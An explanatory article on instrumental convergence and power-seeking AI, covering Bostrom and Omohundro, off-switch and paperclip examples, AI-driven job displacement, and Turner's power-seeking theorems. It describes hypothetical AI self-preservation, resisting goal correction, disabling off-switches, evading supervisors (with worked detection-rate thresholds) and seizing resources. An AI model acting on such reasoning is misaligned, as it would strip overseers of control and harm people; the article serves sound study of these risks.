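# Instrumental convergence and whether advanced AI would leave people any work

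## What does the instrumental convergence argument claim about AI and human work?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable, goal-directed systems with very different ultimate goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The thesis matters to people who study AI risk because it gives them a reason to expect harm from a machine whose makers meant well and whose goal looks harmless.

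The instrumental convergence thesis contains no claim about jobs. It bears on work only when combined with premises about what AI will be able to do, how much energy and material is available, and who controls them. Writers who add those premises can conclude that advanced AI would leave people no role in the economy. It is easy to lose track of how much of that conclusion comes from instrumental convergence and how much from ordinary economics, partly because people often use the same words for two quite different futures.

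### Agents and their goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to how well they serve a goal. A person is an agent, and so is a chess program, though only within the game. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, says he never defines the term there. The commentary describes it as the goal that everything else the agent does is meant to serve.

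An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is one an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Bostrom's example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values a completed tax form for itself, but people with very different plans file one because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly any plan. That makes tax filing a fairly convergent instrumental goal among people in modern societies, even though it isn't an urge.

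Theorists often write an agent's final goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent ranks higher. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each available action $a$ by taking every outcome $o$ that might follow, multiplying its utility by its probability, and adding up:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. None of this requires feelings or consciousness. Clark describes the requirement as "competence aimed at a goal" in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, a newspaper-style column for lay readers. Words like "pursue" need not mean more than that here.

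### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are useful for reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He does not claim that these things are useful for every goal or that every agent is certain to pursue them. He presents the thesis mainly as an aid to prediction. Someone who knew almost nothing about a very intelligent machine's final goals could still guess some of what it would try to get, though not the particular steps it would take to get it.

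He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. On a graph with intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles ("orthogonal"), nearly every point would stand for a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a system that could modify itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would probably soon make itself less intelligent.

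The orthogonality claim is easier to accept because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way but is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still plan superbly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be excellent at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand them. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not mean that giving a machine any goal one likes is easy in practice.

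The argument for danger needs both the orthogonality and convergence theses. Orthogonality alone allows for a superintelligent machine that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi, but such a machine might never disturb anyone. Convergence alone implies that the machine would gather resources, but if great intelligence reliably brought benevolence, it would presumably spend them on something people could approve of. Together, the theses imply a machine with goals that leave people out and a standing reason to acquire what people live on. Bostrom adds that the machine would have a reason to remove threats to itself, and that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

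### The machine that set out to solve a theorem

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, suggested an example of how this could happen. Someone gives a very capable AI the single final goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The AI works out that its computers are too weak for the job, so it takes over all existing computers and then uses the rest of the planet's resources to build more.

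As an invented example, suppose an AI's utility function is 1 if it settles the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. Its chance of success is 20% on its present hardware, 35% if it seizes every computer in the country, and 90% if it converts most of the Earth into computing machinery. The expected utility of each plan equals its chance of success, so an AI that maximises expected utility chooses the third. The utility function includes neither computers nor people. Computers matter only because they raise the chance of success, and people's objections affect the calculation only if they might lower the 90%.

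Now suppose the designers had subtracted 1 for wrecking the Earth. The third plan's value would fall to −0.10, so the AI would leave the planet alone. It would instead choose the second plan and seize the country's computers, because the designers had subtracted nothing for that.

The paperclip maximiser is a deliberately silly illustration, similar to Minsky's case but better known. It is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything in reach, people included, into paperclips or machines for making them. Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not stop the AI from gathering more resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make 32. After making them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and gather more resources for further checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but the AI has no reason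 to stop as long as using resources carries no penalty and no other action scores higher.

### From subgoals to the end of human work

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, connect both theses to a model of economic growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently strips it of control.) The argument from the thesis to the loss of the human role has four steps.

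1. *Similar subgoals.* Capable AI systems with different final goals all come to pursue such things as self-preservation and resources. This assumes that the systems really are agents with goals that reach some way into the future, that they plan well enough to see what would help, and that nobody has given them goals which exclude these subgoals.
2. *Demand for resources.* The systems keep seeking more energy, material and computing power. The assumption here is that more is nearly always worth the cost of getting it. Growiec and Prettner tie this to open-ended goals, ones that no finite achievement completes. Bostrom adds that it depends on technology and competition: an agent that lacks cheap ways to gather and use resources, or that faces rivals as strong as itself, may do better to stay small.
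3. *Conflict with people.* Energy is finite and people need it too, so if the AI makes the decisions, they go short. This assumes that its goals put little or no weight on human welfare, that it is strong enough to prevail, and that taking things pays better than trading or cooperating. In some situations, as Bostrom allows, an AI's best way to reach its own goals might be to promote human welfare, but it would have no reason to continue once the situation changed.
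4. *Loss of the human role.* The AI runs production for its own purposes and has no use for human workers. This assumes that machines can do all the work. An AI that still depended on people to mine ore and repair power lines would have a reason to keep them fed.

AI systems that meet the assumption in the last step are called transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner define it as AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and that would therefore automate all labour if firms and governments used it. Their definition is somewhat more demanding than that of artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Transformative AI must also be useful across the whole economy, including in physical work. They list forecasts of its arrival ranging from 2027 to 2047.

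### Displacement and dispossession

Transformative AI could end human employment even without the first three steps. If machines do every task better and more cheaply, employers have a motive to replace their staff, even when the machines obey every instruction and seek nothing for themselves. The result is displacement, in which people are alive and keep their legal rights but nobody needs to hire them.

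CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* has a convenient case in an imaginary company called Hammer Co. It employs line workers who shape the steel heads and fit the handles, managers who keep the factory running, and people in supply, marketing, sales and accounts. Then a technology firm brings out Hammer Bots, which make hammers far faster than the workers can, along with AI agents for the business side. If the owner buys them, the staff lose their wages. They do not lose their homes by force, or their votes, or their savings, and the bots are after nothing except hammers. (CBS News tells the story to introduce gradual disempowerment, the idea in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that human influence could drain away as institutions replace people with AI step by step.)

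Growiec and Prettner expect machines to displace workers across the economy once human thinking is no longer essential to production. People would then find work only while they cost less than the machines, a contest Growiec and Prettner think people are "destined to lose eventually". The worry has a long history, and Bostrom's paper briefly mentions the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. He remarks that they may have had good instrumental reasons to do so, since the looms made the textile trade more efficient but left the weavers worse off.

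In dispossession, unlike ordinary job loss, people lose control of the resources they live on, and possibly their lives, to AI systems. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an extreme version in an interview covered by Geo News' *Ex-Google engineer stops saving for retirement* (2026). In his account, AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests build their own infrastructure and acquire resources until people can no longer control them. They might then use so much of the Sun's energy that people could no longer live on Earth. This scenario does not depend on employers' decisions or on wages.

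Growiec and Prettner turn the paperclip case into an equation that makes the difference visible. Their AI has taken over the economy and chooses the output of some good $C^{\dagger}$, say paperclips, to solve

$$\max_{C^{\dagger}} \int_0^{\infty} e^{-\rho t}\, u(C^{\dagger}(t))\, dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{K} = Y - C^{\dagger} - \delta K$$

The integral adds up the value $u$ of paperclips over all future time, with later paperclips discounted at the rate $\rho$. Under the constraint, the stock of machines and computers $K$ grows by whatever total output $Y$ is left after paperclips and wear and tear, $\delta K$. Neither the integral nor the constraint includes human consumption. All output goes into paperclips or the machinery that makes them, and since people cannot live without consuming anything, their chance of survival in the model is zero from the moment of takeover. The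 equation shows what follows from assuming that the AI is fully in charge and places no value on people, but it is not evidence that those assumptions will come true.

"No humans left to do work" can describe either displacement or dispossession, and people confuse the two even within a single conversation. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that "human employment will go away" and that nearly everyone would come to rely on government welfare (IBTimes UK, *'Human Employment Will Go Away'*). This is a forecast of displacement, and it assumes a government that can still pay benefits. In the same interview, he put the chance that AI would "completely remove humanity from the equation" at 20% (Business Today, *Anthropic researcher calls for AI slowdown*). That outcome would be dispossession, which welfare payments would not prevent. Both forecasts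 are Lin's own, and Anthropic has not adopted them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, also holds both views. Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that AI and humanoid robots would replace 99% of work within five years, freeing up 60 to 80 hours a week for the people who used to do it. Growiec and Prettner place him among those who consider doom almost certain.

His arguments reached a wider public in Modern Ghana's *The Only 5 Jobs That Will Exist In 2030*, an article about vanishing occupations that mentions instrumental convergence by name and describes a machine so thorough in pursuing its goals that it "leaves no room for us". The article is not evidence for the claim, but it is a fair example of how the claim circulates. Instrumental convergence is a reason to fear that machines might take the resources people live on. Whether an employer in 2030 would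 prefer a machine to a person depends on what each can do and what each costs, and employers could just as easily prefer machines that do not seek power.

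## Why would very different goals lead to the same subgoals?

The informal case for convergence starts with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that designers of any sufficiently advanced system, even this one, would have to guard against harmful behaviour. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that a powerful enough chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

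Omohundro called these tendencies drives, because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Nobody has to program self-protection into the robot. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces it to the assumption that the system acts rationally towards some goal, since being destroyed would stop it from making progress towards almost any goal. Designers who anticipate a drive can try to counteract it, for example with a penalty in the utility function. Bostrom prefers to avoid the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that people resist by willpower.

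In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced each drive to an if-then statement. If an AI's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once somebody has turned it off, then it should try to prevent that. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get more. Almost any simple goal can replace chess in this argument, so he expects different goals to lead to the same subgoals. He grants that the logic fails for some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

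An agent will adopt a subgoal such as avoiding shutdown only if doing so would help it reach its goal and it can work that out. An ordinary chess program ranks only board positions, so it never plans against a power cut. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) calls the worry misguided, reading Omohundro as making a claim about AI that already existed. The drives would indeed describe an ordinary chess program poorly. To resist being unplugged, Omohundro's robot needs a model of the world that includes its own plug and the person reaching for it.

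Bostrom's list has five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He discussed the list at greater length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that later writers added keeping one's options open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of these are forms of power, since each helps an agent achieve its goals. Tarsney, and Gallow in *Instrumental Convergence?*, have tested the thesis with decision theory, but the original reasoning uses hardly any mathematics.

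### Staying in operation

Suppose an agent has a goal that extends into the future. In many scenarios, the agent will be able to advance that goal later if it is still running. It therefore has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own existence.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known example. In Scientific American, he imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off-switch, or even to kill people who might interfere. In his lecture slides, Russell reasons that the robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead, so it must disable the switch. Writing for BBVA OpenMind, he credits the point to Omohundro and adds that it has nothing to do with a biological survival instinct. The argument therefore applies even if machines,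 which did not evolve, have no fear of death.

The last step in the argument needs more support than the slides give it. There must be some chance that a person will press the switch before the coffee arrives, the robot must be able to disable the switch, and the drawbacks of doing so must be smaller than the risk it removes. A robot that is ten seconds from handing over the cup, with nobody near the switch, has little to gain from disabling it. After the delivery, the robot has no reason to stay switched on unless its goal lets it keep checking its work, as in Bostrom's example of an AI that makes 32 paperclips.

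Omohundro (2013) extends the chess robot example in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has reasons to harden its body, store its data in several places and run copies of itself far apart, so that no single accident destroys them all. Omohundro thinks each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

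Bostrom is less sure that a particular copy would matter. Software can move between machines or duplicate itself exactly, so an agent that expects a duplicate to carry on with its goal may lose very little when one machine shuts down. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs that share a goal, where the less capable one destroys itself so that the other can pursue the goal alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that when an agent has several goals, survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set.

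### How much is survival worth?

A small invented example gives a feel for the sizes involved. An agent earns one unit of value a day for 100 days. Each morning there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off for good before it earns anything that day. The chance that it is still running on day $t$ is $0.99^t$, so its expected total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.99^{t} = 99\,(1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 62.8$$

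Without the risk, it would get 100 units. It would give up at most the difference, 37.2 units, to remove the risk, and that is more than a third of what the job could yield.

If the same agent has a two-day job with the same daily risk, it expects $0.99 + 0.9801 = 1.97$ units with the risk and 2 without. It would give up at most 0.03 units for safety, or about 43 minutes of round-the-clock work.

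| The agent's job | Expected total with the risk | Total without it | Most it would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 1.97 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 100 days | 62.8 | 100 | 37.2 |
| 100 days, but each day counts 10% less than the day before | 9.1 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| No end date | 99 | Unlimited | Any finite amount |

The third row shows an impatient agent doing a long job. It cares so little about the later weeks that it would give up less than one day's output to avoid losing them. The incentive to stay in service therefore depends on how far ahead the agent's goal reaches, which can be much less than the length of the job. The last row is the worrying one because it covers goals with no end, such as "keep this company profitable" rather than "book me a flight." An agent that has such a goal and gives every future day equal weight would give up any finite amount of output to stay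 in service.

An agent may also take risks to avoid being shut down. Suppose disabling the switch has only one downside, which is that if people catch the agent trying, they shut it down before it earns anything. The 100-day agent gains by trying as long as its chance of getting caught is below about 37%. For the two-day agent, the threshold is 1.5%. Supervisors who catch one attempt in ten would therefore deter the two-day agent but not the 100-day agent.

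All of this assumes that the work stops when the agent is shut down. If a replacement would take over the next morning and do the job equally well, an agent that cares only about the job getting done loses nothing by being shut down, and even the 100-day agent should give up nothing to avoid it.

### Keeping the same final goal

If somebody changes an agent's final goal, its later actions will serve the new goal instead of the current one. That is usually worse by the standard of the current goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

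*Preference stability* explains this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone murdered, so if he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, even though he would be content with committing murders after taking it. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would refuse a modification that made it lose interest in paperclips. Omohundro's chess robot would resist even being made to value checkers as well as chess, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

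The reasoning covers only final goals, since agents often drop and replace subgoals as they learn more. But an AI with a badly chosen final goal would have a reason to resist the correction its developers would most want to make. Bostrom considers preserving the final goal to be, in a sense, more basic than survival. For software that can switch bodies and copy itself, survival may largely mean that something continues to pursue the same goal.

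There are quite a few exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their final goals. An agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it could gain by adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments and letting others inspect it. In his 2009 transcript, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a less friendly version, in which an agent makes itself value revenge, even when taking it leaves the agent worse off, and shows this to its rivals as a deterrent. An agent might also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children, because they expect to come to love this one for its own sake.

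The need to survive can also lead an agent to change its goals. Omohundro's 2013 article describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to start caring about a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both cases the agent sacrifices part of what it values to keep the rest. Someone who controls whether an AI keeps running may therefore have some leverage over what it pursues.

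The case for keeping a goal also depends on judging the agent "by the standard of tonight's goal". *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to serve a goal it has at the time, so instrumental rationality does not require it to keep any goal. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic says that if she doesn't press it, she goes wrong on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall.

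The two sides are picturing different agents. One judges all future states by its present values $V_0$, so it maximises $E\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right]$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. This agent presses the button. The other judges each state by the values it holds at that time, so it maximises $E\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$ and doesn't have the same reason to press. But another participant in the discussion points out that the second agent would do best to give itself a very easy goal immediately, if it could. Developers who wanted useful work from a machine would probably avoid building such an agent, so the Gandhi reasoning seems to hold for the agents people are likely to want, though not for every agent that could be called rational.

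### Becoming more capable

An agent that predicts and plans better is more likely to reach its goal, whatever the goal is. Omohundro adds that an agent benefits more from an improvement the earlier it makes it. The chess robot has to find and install a better search algorithm only once, and then it benefits in every game it plays afterwards.

Whether self-improvement is a useful subgoal also depends on the time horizon. Suppose the agent that earns one unit a day faces no risk of shutdown and spends five days rewriting itself to work 10% faster. Over 100 days it earns $95 \times 1.1 = 104.5$ units instead of 100. The rewrite breaks even at 55 days, and on any shorter job the agent would earn more by leaving its code alone.

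Omohundro doubts that designers could simply forbid self-improvement. An intelligent system that stood to gain from changing its code would treat a ban as a problem to solve. If its designers blocked access to the code, or gave it something like a revulsion to altering itself, it might build a second system to do the forbidden computations. He also expects a self-improving system to get rid of its irrationalities. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller could drive in circles forever without ending up better off, and a rival who noticed the loop could exploit it to take the traveller's money.

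Bostrom accepts this reasoning but thinks it has limits. Someone who never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having slightly incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. In the standard models, the value of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. Information that will never change a decision is therefore worth nothing, and an agent should not collect it if doing so takes any time or resources. An agent with reliable expert advisers may also have little need to be clever itself. An agent may even stop needing some of the intelligence it has. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

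Human behavior is mixed evidence that agents with different goals would all seek to improve themselves. Omohundro points to the human self-improvement industry, which he put at $8 billion a year. *AI prediction case study 5* answers that many people don't want self-improvement in his sense and reject high-powered careers, and that they should count as evidence against him. On that view, he needs to explain why advanced AI would differ from these people, or why they too would develop the drives if they became superintelligent, and his paper gives no real evidence for either. Bostrom does identify a special case in which an agent would value extra intelligence very highly. If it had open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, it could end up shaping the whole future.

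Better technology is the same idea applied to an agent's tools. In the simplest case, it means getting more of the desired output from the same inputs, as when an algorithm runs faster on the same chips or a bridge takes less steel. Almost any goal that involves building something benefits. The drawbacks include having to learn the new method and fit it in with everything already in place, and if they outweigh the gain, the agent should keep what it has. Bostrom lists reasons why even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for it, or discount the future so heavily that the later benefits never justify the investment. It might also fear losing control one day and not want certain weapons to exist when that happened. Without rivals, it would also have no arms race, which is one of the reasons people develop technology now.

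### Acquiring resources

The chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Omohundro concludes that it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that most people pursue money but far fewer would rob a bank for it, so wanting a resource doesn't settle how far an agent will go to get it. Unlike most people, though, the robot cares about nothing except chess. Omohundro proposes giving machines cooperative goals and subjecting them to laws and enforcement, which is how societies deal with human sociopaths.

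Resources such as chess books depend on more basic ones, which Omohundro lists as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. Having more of these lets an agent do more of almost anything. He expects agents to prefer getting them early, so that they have longer to use them and others don't take them first. If someone else already has them, an agent could get them by trade, manipulation, theft or even murder, and it chooses by weighing the likely gains and losses of each.

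Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could have reason to gather more resources than it needs to run its own mind, because the value of resources depends on what their owner can turn them into. Advanced technology could turn raw matter and energy into more computers, backup systems or defences, and an agent can go on using those long after it has met its basic needs. This reason would apply even to a superintelligence that doesn't care about status or attracting a mate, which drive much human accumulation.

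Even a goal confined to one small place may not limit an agent's demand for resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence cares only about what happens in a certain small volume of space. It could still use material from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of arranging that volume, and then to build more defences around it. If it could build a probe that copies itself as it travels, a single launch would be enough to start collecting resources across a large part of the universe. Each new star system might bring only a tiny benefit, but reaching it would also use very few of the agent's resources. Bostrom adds that discounting the future would not by itself stop the expansion, because the agent would discount the resources used for later probes along with their benefits.

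An agent will stop expanding sooner when expansion is harder, and the coffee robot has no use for a second power station, however easy it would be to get. The LessWrong Wiki mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would limit its own growth.

Gathering resources matters more for the economy than the other subgoals do. A machine that guards its off-switch or final goal comes into conflict mainly with people who try to use the switch or change the goal, but one that gathers resources can affect people who have never heard of it. Energy runs computers, but it also heats homes and goes into making fertiliser. Land can hold data centres or grow food. Hospitals and payroll departments can't use computing hardware that is taken up by an AI's calculations. Money can buy any of these resources wherever they are for sale. The useful resources are nearly the same for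 any large final goal, so even an AI that calculates digits of pi could use a wheat field for solar panels.

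## Can the claim be proved mathematically?

Researchers have proved versions of the claim, but only for simplified agents in simplified worlds. Bostrom's wording, that some things are useful for "a wide range" of goals, is too loose to prove. To get a theorem, researchers have to define goals, power, and what it means for something to be true of most goals. The proofs are mostly counting arguments. How far each proof applies to real AI depends on its definitions and its assumptions about the agent's goals, skill and surroundings.

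### A game for one player

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). It resembles a one-player board game with a finite number of squares, called states. On each square the player chooses among a few moves, called actions, and each action leads to another square, sometimes with a roll of the dice. Where the player lands depends only on the present square, the move and any dice roll, not on earlier moves. The player always knows which square it is on.

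A reward function gives every square a number, which the player collects each turn it spends there. In these proofs, the reward function represents the agent's final goal. A policy specifies a move for every square. Because the game has no last turn, the model discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a $\gamma$ close to 1. An optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted total.

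Shutdown is a square whose only move leads back to itself, so an agent that enters it stays there forever and keeps collecting that square's reward. The reward could be high if the agent's goal favours being off.

### Power as a number

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Take one state $s$ and one reward function $R$. The best discounted total that an agent could earn from there, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, measures how well it can achieve that particular goal. Averaging over many reward functions, drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, measures how well placed it is for goals in general. With two adjustments, this average is what they call POWER:

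$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward of the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front converts the total reward over all future time, which would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1, into a kind of average per step.

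Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent on the shutdown square gets a single draw, so its POWER is the average draw, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This is much milder than seeking power in the everyday sense. A robot that walks around a vase keeps more options open than one that breaks it, and Turner and colleagues use this as an example of what their results predict.

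They show that an optimal agent need not seek POWER. In one small environment, a choice leads either to a state with POWER 3/4 or to a state with POWER 2/3. Every long-run outcome available from the weaker state is also available from the stronger one. But with independent uniform rewards, going to the weaker state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the stronger state is a detour for most goals. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can raise it without changing which state is better for most goals.

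POWER also ignores what an agent knows. Under some policy, you would pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a second version, which scores each state by the policy the agent would actually find instead of the best one that exists.

### Two doors

A small invented example illustrates most of the argument. An agent faces two doors. One leads to shutdown. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent must choose one and stay there for good. That makes four possible final states. Each one's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and for now only the final state's reward counts.

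An optimal agent goes to the final state with the highest reward. Each of the four states has a 1/4 chance of being the best, because the four draws are interchangeable and ties have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Three of the four are behind the corridor door, so the agent takes that door with probability 3/4. The result is the same for a flat distribution and a bell curve.

| Final states behind the shutdown door | Final states behind the corridor door | Chance that the corridor door is better |
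|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 1 | 99 | 99/100 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

The last row shows that the numbers depend on how the modeller counts the off states, which makes them harder to read as forecasts. A modeller who records three ways of being off, perhaps because the machine could be parked in any of three places, gets 1/2 instead of 3/4, although the machine is the same. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* bases one of its objections on this sensitivity.

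Patience matters too. Suppose the corridor has a reward of its own, drawn in the same way, and the draws are uniform between 0 and 1. An agent with discount rate $\gamma$ then compares the shutdown reward with a weighted average of the corridor's reward and the best room's. The chance that it takes the corridor door works out as

$$P(\text{corridor}) = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}$$

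With $\gamma = 0$, the agent looks only one step ahead. There is one state behind each door at that distance, so the chance is 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it rises to 72.5%.

These results depend on the rewards being independent draws from one distribution. Suppose designers who want the machine to accept shutdown let that state's reward range from 0 to 2, while the rooms' rewards still range from 0 to 1 and the corridor's own reward is again ignored. Half the time, the shutdown reward is above 1 and therefore higher than every room's. The other half of the time, it has the same distribution as a room's reward and is the highest one time in four. Shutdown is now best with probability 5/8, and the chance that the corridor door is best falls from 75% to 37.5%. If the shutdown reward ranged only from 0 to 1/2, the corridor door's chance would rise to about 97%.

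Correlated rewards also change the answer. If the three rooms differ only in wallpaper colour and the agent doesn't care about wallpaper, all three have the same reward. There are then only two draws, and the chance is 1/2.

### What "most reward functions" means

If the answer depends this much on the distribution, a theorem about "most" goals seems to need the right distribution, and nobody knows what that is. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER has the same problem. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state.

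They solve this by taking any reward function and shuffling its values among the states. Suppose the four final states are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers to the states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. The set containing a reward function and all its reshuffled versions is called its orbit.

The proof starts with any assignment in which shutdown has the highest reward and swaps that reward with the first room's, which makes the corridor door the better choice. Two different starting assignments never produce the same result, so at least as many assignments favour the corridor as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit that shutdown can't win.

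"Most reward functions" has a precise and fairly weak meaning. Within every orbit, at least as many members favour keeping options open as favour the opposite. The two groups can be equal in size, although the proof also rules out the reverse claim when one side has strictly more options that matter.

The same method applies to distributions. In the example with the designers' bonus, the designers could have given the wider range, from 0 to 2, to any of the four final states. If shutdown gets it, the agent takes the corridor door with probability 37.5%. If one of the rooms gets it, the probability is 87.5%. The agent is therefore more likely than not to take the corridor in three of the four cases, and the four probabilities average 75%, as before. But the designers put the bonus on shutdown deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every version equal weight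 and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

One of their results holds at every discount rate, but it also requires a strict symmetry in the environment. The futures that one action makes possible must contain a copy of the futures that the other action makes possible, once some of the states are relabelled, and the agent must have no other way to reach either set of futures. They concede that this requirement is hard to satisfy.

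Another result applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward in the long run ($\gamma = 1$). These agents tend not to end up in any one state if they could have settled in others. For example, a robot tends not to settle in the exact centre of a room, though it may pass through. It can't leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. Similarly, in Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

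Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet know when seeking POWER would disempower other agents. Their theorems cover agents that follow an optimal policy in finite, fully observable environments. Real tasks are seldom fully observable, and trained systems rarely follow an optimal policy.

### Dropping the assumption of optimal choice

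Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the swapping argument barely uses optimality. It needs a decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for every setting leading to outcome set $A$, $n$ rearrangements lead to $B$ instead, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$.

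In the paper's small example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and dying is best in two of them. The two rearrangements give $n = 2$, and the same reasoning gives $n = 3$ for the two doors.

Many odd procedures qualify, including a Pac-Man that chooses an outcome at random, one that rolls a die and dies only on a 1, and one that always picks the outcome it values least. A Pac-Man that heads for the ghost whatever its settings would not qualify. Because the theorem covers so many procedures, it is less alarming than its title. An agent that picks at random "tends to" survive only because the model contains more ways of being alive than of being dead, which is no reason to fear it.

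It also matters whether the settings control how an agent rates moves or how it rates final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first moves. An agent that rates the moves themselves will choose something other than climbing down the ladder for four-fifths of the rearrangements of its ratings. If every other move were fatal, that agent would tend to die, while one that rates final outcomes would tend to climb down and live. The worrying tendency therefore belongs to agents that choose by final outcome.

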